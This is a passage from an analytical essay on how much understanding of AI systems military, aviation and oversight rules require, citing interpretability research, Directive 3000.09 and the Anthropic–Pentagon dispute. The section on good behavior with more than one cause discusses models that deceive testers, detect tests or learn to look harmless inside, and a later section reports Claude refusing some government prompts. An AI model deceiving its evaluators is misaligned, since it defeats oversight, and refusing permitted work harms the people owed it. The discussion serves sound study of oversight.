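Engineers can often repair an opaque network without mechanistic understanding, but they can't be very sure what they have repaired. If the vehicle classifier marks water tanks as vehicles, they can add a few thousand pictures of water tanks to its training data and retrain it. The new version may then pass a test on water tanks. But if the old one had responded to any round rim with a long shadow, the new one may still mark grain silos as vehicles, and the engineers won't know until it does. Caruana and colleagues, by contrast,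 could edit a single term in their model and see that nothing else had changed.

For ordinary classifiers, this is the best argument for the weak claim, but it doesn't support the strong one. The person who retrains the network needs the diagnosis, while the officer only needs to know that the classifier draws boxes around water tanks and whether the new version still does.

### Good behavior with more than one cause

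Amodei is concerned with systems much more capable than the vehicle classifier. He thinks training might unintentionally produce a model that deceives people or seeks power. Testers can look for these tendencies by talking to the model, but a deceptive model would give reassuring answers too. He compares this method to asking someone whether he is a terrorist.

The difficulty is easy to state with Bayes' rule. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that a model behaves well because it has the aims its developers intended, $H_2$ the hypothesis that it behaves well only where bad behavior would be noticed, and $E$ the evidence that it passed its tests. Then

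$$\frac{P(H_1\mid E)}{P(H_2\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H_1)}{P(E\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

If both kinds of model would pass 99 per cent of the tests, the first fraction on the right is 1, so the tests do not change the testers' odds, and neither would a thousand more of the same kind.

The two classifiers in the sandy exercise ground presented a similar problem, which testing on a paved road could solve. Unlike those classifiers, a capable language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, so testers can't be certain that any new test will distinguish the two hypotheses. Evidence from inside the model might distinguish them, if the computations behind deceptive answers differ from those behind honest ones.

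Amodei also wants developers to treat what they learn from a model's internals like a hidden exam, and to be very hesitant to train the model on it. Otherwise training might teach the model to look harmless on the inside as well, and developers would then learn no more from its internals than from its answers.

Amodei's company sells such models and hopes to gain commercially from interpretability, but his argument doesn't require us to trust him. It does require $H_2$ to be likely enough to worry about. $H_2$ isn't that likely for a vehicle classifier, so the argument gives no reason to look inside one. For a frontier model, it gives a better reason to look inside than any of the other three arguments, because more testing may not be a substitute. Testing still has some value, since testers can try to make tests look like ordinary use and can monitor the model once it is in service.

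### Mechanisms too complex to predict from

A person can know every step of a computation without being able to predict its result. Creel notes that running some programs may be the only way to learn their output. In a small neural network, she adds, someone could trace every unit's response to an image and still not know why the network classified it correctly. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as an ideal, objects more generally to the assumption that people who can see a system know how it works and can govern it.

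Even readable models can become too large to read in full. Besides the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues built one that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 facts about each patient and more than 4,000 terms. They discussed three patients and the six terms that mattered most for each, rather than the whole model. They suggest sorting the terms by importance. This helps, but a term that is disastrous for a few patients and irrelevant to everyone else might rank near the bottom, and the asthma rule showed that such terms are worth finding.

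Kästner and Crook reply that nobody needs to go through a network parameter by parameter. Researchers look for patterns, which recur in many places. Olah and colleagues studied a group of curve-detecting units in one image network. The group has about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe what it does. To check the description, one researcher used it to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the copy responded to images much as the original did.

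That is a good answer to the charge that mechanisms are hopelessly complex, at least for small parts of some networks. It also changes the claim, because the useful product of this work was a short summary. Such a summary is closer to knowledge of the working principle than to a trace of the computation, although it rests on much better evidence than the second officer had. Someone who knows how a network detects curves does not yet know how often it will mistake a water tank for a military tank. Kästner and Crook accept that research on mechanisms will not predict everything a model does in real use.

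So the argument from untested conditions supports only a modest claim, that people can use knowledge of the mechanism to decide what to test and what to watch for. The argument from repair loses less force, because an engineer investigating one failure has to understand only the part that failed, and she already knows the computation's result.

### What a readable model costs

If developers must use models that people can read, they may have to use less accurate ones. The pneumonia project chose logistic regression, which scored 0.77 on the dataset where the neural networks scored 0.86. A hospital that uses the less accurate model will misjudge some patients whom the other would have judged correctly, and they may die as a result.

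Rudin calls it a myth that there must be such a trade-off. She finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests. In data from Broward County in Florida, three rules did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Length also has a cost of its own. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of the entries, and their mistakes are independent, the share of 130-factor forms with at least one error is

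$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

The pneumonia case supports her too. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the later readable model was as accurate as the best neural networks from the 1990s on the same data.

She also offers a theoretical reason. Let $L(f)$ be the error of a model $f$, and $f^{*}$ the most accurate model anyone has found. The **Rashomon set** contains every model that is nearly as good:

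$$\{\,f : L(f)\le L(f^{*})+\epsilon\,\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small loss of accuracy that people are willing to accept. If the data allow many such models, then probably at least one of them is simple enough to read. Rudin suspects that this happens often but does not claim to have shown it. The same idea also supports the worry about right answers for bad reasons, because a large Rashomon set can contain both the classifier that relies on outlines and the one that relies on tracks.

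Rudin's evidence is strongest for tabular data. For images, she points to networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of birds in the training pictures. These were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, but harder to train. She proposes a law against opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions, but only where a readable model performs equally well. Such a law would have ruled out COMPAS but would not affect frontier models, since nobody has a short list of rules that can write software or summarise an intelligence report.

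The objection about accuracy does not apply to those models, because Kästner and Crook, like Amodei, want researchers to study the opaque models rather than replace them with simpler ones. This research takes time and money, and it might delay permission to use the models. Kästner and Crook think it may be worthwhile only where the stakes are high.

All four arguments survive the objections in some form, but none establishes the strong claim. The pneumonia case and the argument from untested conditions show that someone should know what a system relies on, which clever testing can often reveal. Only the arguments about repair and about the causes of good behavior give a reason to study the computations themselves. The repair argument applies to the people who build and maintain a system, while the argument about causes applies to whoever decides that a frontier model is safe to release and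 may require that person to have knowledge that nobody yet has.

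## The case that different people owe different kinds of understanding

The engineer and the officer need to know different things about the vehicle classifier because they have different jobs. Some writers conclude that we can't determine what kind of understanding a duty requires without knowing who must understand the system and for what task. Military texts are compatible with this view, since US directives use the phrase "relevant personnel" and the UK's principle of understanding has a similar qualification.

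### Four questions about one system

The philosopher Carlos Zednik (2021) develops the idea in *Solving the Black Box Problem*. He treats opacity as a relation between a system and a person, so one network can be opaque to its operator and less so to its creator. To make it transparent is to give each person the knowledge that their role requires. Zednik borrows from cognitive science to sort the questions people ask. Applied to the vehicle classifier, they are:

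- *What* does it do? It draws boxes around objects with certain outlines and shadows.
- *Why* is that an appropriate thing to do? Military vehicles tend to have such outlines, and civilian trucks don't. The answer concerns the world more than the network.
- *How* does it get from the image to the box? The answer is a series of computational steps.
- *Where* in the network does each step happen? The answer names particular units or weights.

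Operators, outside examiners and people affected by a decision mostly ask what and why. Creators, who have to repair and improve the system, also need to know how and where. The engineer's trace showed how and where the water-tank error arose, so it was of little use to the operator.

The framework is less helpful if people are unlikely to ask the questions they should. A judge, for example, may never think to ask what COMPAS leaves out, and may misuse the score as a result. A duty to understand has to start from what could go wrong in someone's task, including problems they wouldn't think of.

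Arthur Holland Michel applies a similar approach to weapons in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. He distinguishes **predictability** (whether people can anticipate what a system will do) from **understandability** (whether they can make sense of why it does it). How much predictability and understandability a person needs depends on the system, the setting and the person.

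Holland Michel also distinguishes technical from operational unpredictability. A system is technically unpredictable if it may not perform as it did in testing. It is operationally unpredictable if people can't foresee its individual actions, which can be true even of a system that works perfectly. A drone that maps tunnels by itself may be very reliable, but nobody can foresee where it will turn, because nobody knows what it will encounter. The first officer's table reduces technical unpredictability but does little to reduce operational unpredictability. A commander can often accept operational unpredictability, provided he knows how the drone responds to the things it may encounter. An investigator who arrives after the drone has injured someone already knows what it did and needs to find out why.

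### Engineers, investigators and flight crews

European aviation has a developed example of such a division. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules, published *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. It defines explainability broadly, as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It then treats two groups of recipients of this information separately.

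Engineers, approval authorities and accident investigators receive what EASA calls development and post-operational explainability. They need enough information to analyse the model and its individual outputs, and they usually have time to study that information. The system must also record the data investigators need to reconstruct what it did and how the crew interacted with it.

Pilots and air traffic controllers receive operational explainability. Their explanations must be clear, relevant to the decision at hand, and early enough to use. If a system advises a crew to divert to another airport, it helps them to know that a storm will probably close their destination within twenty minutes. A list of the network's active features would not help, nor would a good explanation that came after landing. An engineer investigating why the system overlooked a nearer airport would want the recorded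 inputs, the training data and perhaps the internal computations.

EASA also wants developers to monitor whether a system's inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for, and to train crews for cases where they don't. Monitoring takes over part of the task of noticing changed conditions, which the earlier argument for behavioral understanding left to the user. But a monitor can check only the boundaries that someone thought to specify. The understanding expected of engineers isn't necessarily mechanistic, either. Methods that score each input's influence would meet some of the requirements, and these methods provide knowledge of the working principle.

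The 2024 document is guidance. In November 2025 EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which builds on that guidance and takes account of the EU's AI Act. EASA accepted comments until February 2026 and planned a second proposal to apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. A notice of proposed amendment is not binding, so the division was still only a proposal at that stage.

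### What an overseer must know

Research on human oversight calls the knowledge an overseer needs **epistemic access**. Sterz and co-authors (2024) made it one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with the power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) summarises this condition as knowing enough about the system and understanding the consequences of one's own interventions.

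"Enough" leaves the amount open, but the second requirement calls for knowledge that neither a failure table nor a trace of the network provides. An operator who dismisses one of the classifier's boxes has to know what the drone will do next. It might fly on, circle back for another look, or pass the decision to someone else.

Gaube and colleagues describe in more detail what overseers must be aware of: the environment, the system's states, processes and outputs, the risks, and the available interventions and their likely effects. They treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and intervenes when the evidence is strong enough. Examples of cues are an unusual pattern of outputs, a broken professional rule, or a mismatch between training and use. The cues have to reach the overseer in time, and the overseer has to notice and interpret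 them correctly.

Decision theory gives a simple account of "strong enough". Let $p$ be the probability that an output is wrong, given the cues, $M$ the harm of letting an error through, and $N$ the harm of intervening needlessly. Intervening has the lower expected harm when $pM>(1-p)N$, which is the same as

$$p>\frac{N}{N+M}$$

If a missed error does nine times as much harm as a needless intervention, an overseer should intervene whenever the chance of error exceeds 10 per cent. To apply this rule, she needs a behavioral understanding of roughly how often the system is wrong when a given cue appears. Someone who understood the mechanism might choose better cues to show on her screen, but that person could be the screen's designer rather than the overseer.

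The knowledge an overseer needs also depends on what the oversight is meant to achieve. In the least demanding case that Gaube and colleagues describe, a human takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, and must understand the situation well at that moment. Detecting individual errors requires some independent way to judge the outputs. The most demanding aim is for the human and the system together to do better than either alone, so the human has to know when to trust the system and when to overrule it. Gaube and colleagues think effective oversight may require explanations, but warn that explanations don't guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

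They also assign overseers, such as those in their hospital example, to different layers. These deal with single outputs, patterns over many outputs, or regulations and contracts. People in one layer pass on what they can't fix themselves. A radiologist who keeps finding false alarms doesn't have to know what causes them, but she has to know whom to report them to. A governance committee can restrict the system to certain patients, and a clinical lead can suspend it and inform the vendor.

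### Where the knowledge runs out

A divided duty seems to answer every complaint about what the officer doesn't know, because somebody else is supposed to know it. This works only if somebody does know it and tells her. Let $k$ be the probability that anyone at the start of the chain knows about a given fault, and $q_i$ the probability that the warning survives handover $i$. Then the probability that the officer hears of the fault is

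$$k\,q_1q_2\cdots q_n$$

With three handovers that each preserve nine warnings in ten, and a developer who knows about half the faults, she hears of about 36 per cent of them. Perfect communication would raise this only to 50 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

Handovers fail for ordinary reasons, such as diffuse responsibility and poor communication. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system used in hiring, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse between two officially appointed overseers. Two people may also each know only part of what they need to predict a failure. The engineer may know that the classifier relies on shadows, and the officer may know that the valley is overcast from November to March. Unless they talk to each other, neither will expect the classifier to fail there all winter.

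The case is harder when $k$ is low. The developer of the vehicle classifier may not know whether it relies on outlines or tracks, and the developer of a frontier model has a far larger and less orderly system to explain. A divided duty then identifies who should have had the knowledge, but it doesn't settle whether anyone may use the system without it. Its defenders can say that a developer must admit what it doesn't know and users must then stay within what the tests support. This rule is sensible, but it restates the behavioral position. Someone who holds the weak claim, that a responsible person must know how the system computes, would forbid the use.

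So assigning knowledge to roles resolves the disagreement only where somebody has the mechanistic understanding. EASA's arrangement is easier to defend because it covers systems with a defined function and defined operating conditions. The makers of such a system can at least investigate it with those conditions in mind, whereas the makers of a general-purpose model have no defined function or conditions to start from.

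### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Even a developer that claims to know its model's limits may have trouble passing this knowledge on. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

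Anthropic's stated reason for the restriction on weapons was that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, given how grave a mistake could be. In January 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He said that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in its own operations. He was claiming behavioral understanding, the type of knowledge that a divided duty expects a developer to share.

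But Anthropic attached its warning to a contractual ban and also defended its restrictions as essential to its purpose and values, so a customer could reasonably wonder how much of the refusal rested on test results. The Pentagon's own testers could have checked a table of failure rates more easily than a general judgement about reliability, and the table would have been useful even to a customer that rejected the ban.

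The Pentagon's objection was mainly about who decides. Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had not raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. In February his spokesman said the Pentagon did not want to use AI to develop weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The government has a serious case. Commanders answer for military operations and know the conditions better than a software company does, and a model that refused requests in combat could get people killed.

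The Pentagon and outside cloud providers also test each new Claude model before use, with prompts that resemble real tasks, and compare its responses with human ones. If behavioral understanding is enough, a customer with good testers can get much of it without relying on the developer's claims.

Neither side can easily obtain the other's part, however. Anthropic doesn't supervise the tests, can't see the Pentagon's prompts and can't directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model. The government version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't access the scores. The Pentagon, meanwhile, did not train the model. Since failure rates depend on context, estimating the rate for autonomous weapons would require both Anthropic's experience with Claude and the Pentagon's knowledge of how it would use Claude.

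Developers and government users can exchange information better, as they did in 2025 after a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and other companies to fix it. But distrust increased after an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's use in an operation. The under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic later cited the question against the company. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the morality or legality of the operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use. Developers will struggle to warn users about a model's limits if asking how they use it is treated as hostile.

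In March 2026, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The memorandum behind the decision warned that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party". On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. It held that the designation did not meet the definition in 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

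In the latest ruling, on 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit went the other way and upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under a different law. That law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may manipulate a system, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority reasoned that Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic had no access afterwards. It did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

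The majority found the Pentagon's fear reasonable partly because Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would breach its terms. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), adds that the dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

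Neither ruling decides whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons. At the appeal hearing, of the two judges who later formed the majority, one called the model "a fundamental black box" and the other called it "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If nobody can be sure when a model will refuse an order, the Pentagon has a reason not to depend on it in combat. The same uncertainty is also a reason not to let the model select targets by itself, as Anthropic argued, and that reason applies to models from vendors that impose no restrictions too.

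The government has responded by trying to learn more for itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 moves the testing of frontier models into the national security agencies, which are to have their own test range and evaluation methods. It also requires that no company be able to disable or materially modify a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, describes this in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Horowitz, as a response to dependence on technology that the government "did not design" and "cannot replicate". More testing would make the agencies less dependent on a developer's account of how its model behaves. It would help less with questions that only the developer could investigate, and it can't make a developer share knowledge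 that the developer doesn't have.

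## What military doctrine and the law of war require

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012, long before it argued with Anthropic about Claude, and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further help once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It sets different requirements for the people who design, test, approve and use these weapons.

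The directive would cover the vehicle classifier if it found targets for an armed drone. It probably wouldn't cover the classifier on an unarmed surveillance drone, because it excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons. An officer might still use the boxes the classifier draws around vehicles to aim artillery. The directive probably doesn't cover a language model that summarises intelligence reports either, even if commanders pick targets from its summaries.

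### Performance against an enemy who adapts

Most of the directive concerns how weapons perform. Testing, training and doctrine must together provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against an enemy who takes practicable countermeasures. This requires a good deal of behavioral understanding. The first officer's table would not be enough, because it has no row for camouflage nets, one of the most obvious countermeasures.

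The glossary defines a failure by its result, as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed. The possible causes range from coding errors to decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Developers don't have to eliminate failures. They have to bring the probability and consequences of unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. If $p_i$ is the probability of a failure of kind $i$ and $c_i$ the harm it does, this means roughly

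$$\sum_i p_i c_i\le h$$

where $h$ is the expected harm that the Pentagon will accept. Testers can estimate each $p_i$ from trials without knowing how a network computes. But the sum omits every kind of failure that nobody has thought of. Testing must therefore include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", although the directive doesn't specify whether the analysis has to find the cause.

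The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by showing which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status". These clauses are satisfied if an operator can see that the drone is tracking a vehicle and knows how to stop the drone, even if she doesn't know why it chose that vehicle.

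Testers need to know more about the weapon's structure than operators do. The directive refers to a "state transition matrix", which records how a system can move from one operating state to another. For a simple armed drone that is searching, tracking or engaging, in that order, it might be

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ means that the drone can pass directly from state $i$ to state $j$. The 0 in the first row means that it can't go straight from searching to engaging. If a software update turned that 0 into a 1, the testers might have to test the whole weapon again. The matrix describes the working principle of the drone, but it contains nothing about the classifier inside. Retraining the classifier could leave every entry as it was and still change which objects the drone starts to track.

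### Who must be able to explain what

One design rule goes beyond performance and requires developers to use appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Appropriateness depends partly on how bad an unintended engagement could be, so a more dangerous weapon calls for more transparency, auditability and explainability. This rule, which was not in the 2012 version, is the best evidence in the directive for a duty of mechanistic understanding.

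The wording weakens that evidence. The personnel must be able to explain the technology and the data, but they do not have to explain each output. The weapon does not have to explain itself, and nobody has to explain it to the operator. An engineer could minimally comply by describing the training images and the algorithm that adjusted the network's weights, without explaining the trained network itself.

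On a fuller reading, she must be able to explain why the weapon mistakes water tanks for military tanks. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the directive ties the rule to the risk of unintended engagements, and the thin account would do little to prevent one. But she could give that explanation from experiments with altered images. The explanation requires knowledge of the working principle, but nothing in the rule's wording requires her to trace the computations.

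The directive also applies five ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The Traceable principle requires relevant personnel to have an "appropriate understanding of the technology", how it was developed and how to operate it. It mentions transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, all of which concern how people built the system. Good records of the sandy exercise ground would do much to meet this requirement. They might also show that every military vehicle in the training images had left tracks, but a reader would have to think to check for that.

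The Reliable principle requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. This is nearly identical to the behavioral position. The requirement suits a vehicle classifier better than a general-purpose model, whose uses would first have to be defined.

Many autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development starts. The officials must verify that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and the directive gives the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to consider. There may be no finished system to test at this stage, so they have to consider how the weapon is supposed to pick targets. They could read the rule about length and heat in a hand-written program, but for a network they can read only a plan, such as "it will recognise outlines", and training may produce a network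 that does something else.

Officials must approve the weapon a second time before it is fielded. They check test results and confirm that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data and how the weapon is used. They must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior. No clause expressly requires them to establish that the trained network uses the logic they approved. A classifier that had learned to recognize vehicles by the tracks they leave on the ground, instead of by their outlines, could pass both reviews if nobody had tested it on a paved road.

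### Functioning, capabilities and limitations

The heads of the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command have the main duty to train people. They must set up and review training so that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The phrase dates from 2012, and the 2023 text contains it twice, once in this duty and once in the checks before fielding. A looser duty requires the same officials to certify that operators have been trained in "system capabilities", doctrine and tactics, but does not mention functioning or limitations.

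Lawyers usually presume that each word in a list adds something, so "functioning" should mean more than how well the system works. It could mean the cues and steps by which the system finds its targets, or the computations themselves. The rest of the sentence supports the first meaning. Operators and commanders must understand how the system functions when an enemy interferes, and an enemy who hangs up nets removes some of the classifier's cues without changing its weights. It would also be odd for a clause about training to require every drone operator in the armed forces to know a network's internal features without stating this more plainly. The phrase therefore most likely requires behavioral understanding and some knowledge of the working principle. On this reading, the second officer's knowledge of outlines and shadows counts, but it might not if the clause mentioned only "capabilities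 and limitations".

The paragraphs on other senior officers add little about understanding. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff develops joint doctrine and training, and the Vice Chairman takes part in the senior reviews. Combatant commanders, who direct US forces in a region such as the Pacific or a field such as cyber operations, must use weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and training. Defenders of the behavioral position advise users to stay within tested conditions, and this rule requires commanders to do so. Commanders can comply only if the testers have told them what was tested.

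The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the separate duty to train operators and commanders.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines all four words. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads the memorandum as part of a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first left AI companies fairly free.

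*Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, "under given conditions". *Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended ones. Both are behavioral, but they are not equally easy to establish. If $r_c$ is again the share of military vehicles that the classifier finds in context $c$, testers can measure reliability by estimating $r_c$ for each intended context. Robustness is closer to

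$$\min_{c\in C} r_c$$

where $C$ also includes contexts that nobody intended. Over clear weather and light rain the minimum is 60 per cent. With nets added it might be 50 per cent or 5. Nobody can finish listing what belongs in $C$, so testers have to choose which contexts to try, and knowing what the classifier relies on would help them choose.

*Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An overseer with a good display and a stop button can do this if she knows which signs indicate a problem.

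*Steerability* is the only one of the four that refers to a system's internals. It is the ability to shape "the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. Shaping a network doesn't require mechanistic understanding, because engineers do it whenever they train one, even though they can't read the result. Checking the result is harder, because tests of outputs may not distinguish a model that has the intended aims from one that only appears to. If "internal behavior" is meant literally, someone may have to examine a system's internals to confirm that it is steerable. The definition leaves open whether good outputs are sufficient evidence.

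The memorandum also orders an AI curriculum, in which personnel must learn to use AI in line with the applicable guidance and "maintain literacy on the current AI frontier", including its capabilities and limitations. This covers frontier AI in general, whereas the directive concerns the capabilities and limitations of the particular system an operator uses. An officer could know what language models tend to get wrong without knowing how often the one she uses makes those mistakes.

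The published memorandum doesn't use the words "explainable" or "transparent". The omission makes the future of the directive's rule on explainable technology uncertain, though it doesn't repeal the rule. The memorandum, dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary) 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive in line with the new policy. No update had appeared publicly by early December 2026, so the 2023 wording is still the latest public version. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, which may contain additional requirements.

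### From starting an attack to monitoring one

The Joint Staff approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the document and described it in an article that NDTV republished. According to the doctrine, a human currently initiates actions. It envisions future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and allows that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

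Such a change would alter what people need to know. An officer who starts each attack herself can examine one box at a time, and an explanation of that box might help her. If she monitors a system that starts dozens of attacks, she has to notice when something is going wrong across many of them, so she needs to know the system's usual error rate and the signs that it is operating outside the conditions it was tested in. The doctrine warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight" and leaves commanders responsible for complying with the law of war. It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but, according to Bloomberg, doesn't supply them. None of the passages Bloomberg quotes requires anyone to explain an output.

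One passage does depend on how systems work, perhaps without its drafters intending it. AI may compare target data from several platforms, the doctrine suggests, to corroborate what each has found. Suppose two drones both watch a civilian truck, and each drone's classifier wrongly marks 2 trucks in 100. If their errors are independent, both will mark the same truck with probability

$$0.02\times0.02=0.0004$$

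or 4 times in 10,000. If both networks learned the same shortcut and both can see the misleading cue, they may make the same mistakes, and the figure could be close to 200 in 10,000. A targeting officer who treats the second drone as an independent witness could then be wrong by a factor of fifty. To know how much the agreement is worth, someone must either test the two systems together or know what each relies on.

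### What allies have promised

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is not legally binding. Its training duty aims for sound judgment and less automation bias, and a person can achieve both by knowing when a system fails. The Declaration also calls for transparency to relevant defence personnel, but only about methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation, much as the Pentagon's Traceable principle does.

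NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called "Explainability and Traceability". Under it, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. The principle also covers verification and validation. Its title suggests that somebody should be able to explain a system's outputs, but an alliance member could argue that a well-documented and well-tested system satisfies the text. The word "appropriately" lets whoever applies the principle decide whether documentation and testing are enough.

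Britain has explained more fully what it means by understanding. Its 2022 policy on defence AI, which the Ministry of Defence implemented in 2024 through a directive called JSP 936, requires that relevant individuals appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The policy's commentary says the required understanding depends on a person's role and may include a system's general characteristics, the right environment for using it, its performance and the ways it can fail. The commentary acknowledges that some machine learning systems are hard to explain fully, and accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs if this satisfies the people accountable for the system. This comes close to officially stating that behavioral understanding can be enough, at least for some roles.

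### What a commander must foresee

These documents are mostly policy, which a government can rewrite more easily than it can change the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. That law's most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but never ratified the protocol, though the Pentagon's directive separately requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

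Article 57 requires precautions in attack. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians, as far as is feasible. They must also refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

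All of this concerns what an attack will do. Suppose a commander considers letting an armed drone attack everything the classifier marks on a road with 10 military vehicles and 100 civilian trucks, in clear weather and at close range. From the first officer's table he can expect it to hit about 9.5 of the military vehicles and 2 of the trucks:

$$10\times0.95=9.5,\qquad 100\times0.02=2$$

Whether two trucks and their drivers are too great a loss is a legal and moral judgment, but he has the numbers he needs to make it. Explaining how the network recognises a vehicle would not improve those numbers.

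Suppose the truck drivers have hung nets over their loads against the sun. If nobody has tested the classifier on netted trucks, it might still falsely mark 2 in 100, or it might mark 40, and the commander might hit 2 trucks or 40. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general whose troops besieged Sarajevo, international judges asked what a reasonably well-informed person in his position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected. Such a person would know that the table has no row for nets. Under the law, the commander could have the drone tested on a few netted trucks, keep it away from the road, or use a weapon whose effects he can foresee. None of these options requires him to examine the network's computations.

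Article 57 could still come to require mechanistic understanding, because it requires armies to do everything "feasible" to verify targets. States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. If engineers one day gave operators a tool that reliably showed, within a second, that a system had drawn a box around an object based on little more than a shadow, checking it might become a feasible way to verify a target. An army that ignored the tool's results could then breach Article 57, although no one had that knowledge in 2026.

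Article 36 applies earlier and binds the state rather than the commander. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the 1987 commentary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the reviewers must consider the weapon's normal or expected use but need not foresee every possible misuse. They need something like the list from the behavioral position, which covers where the weapon works, how it fails, and where the tested conditions end. If soldiers are likely to use the weapon outside those conditions, the reviewers also need to know what happens just outside them.

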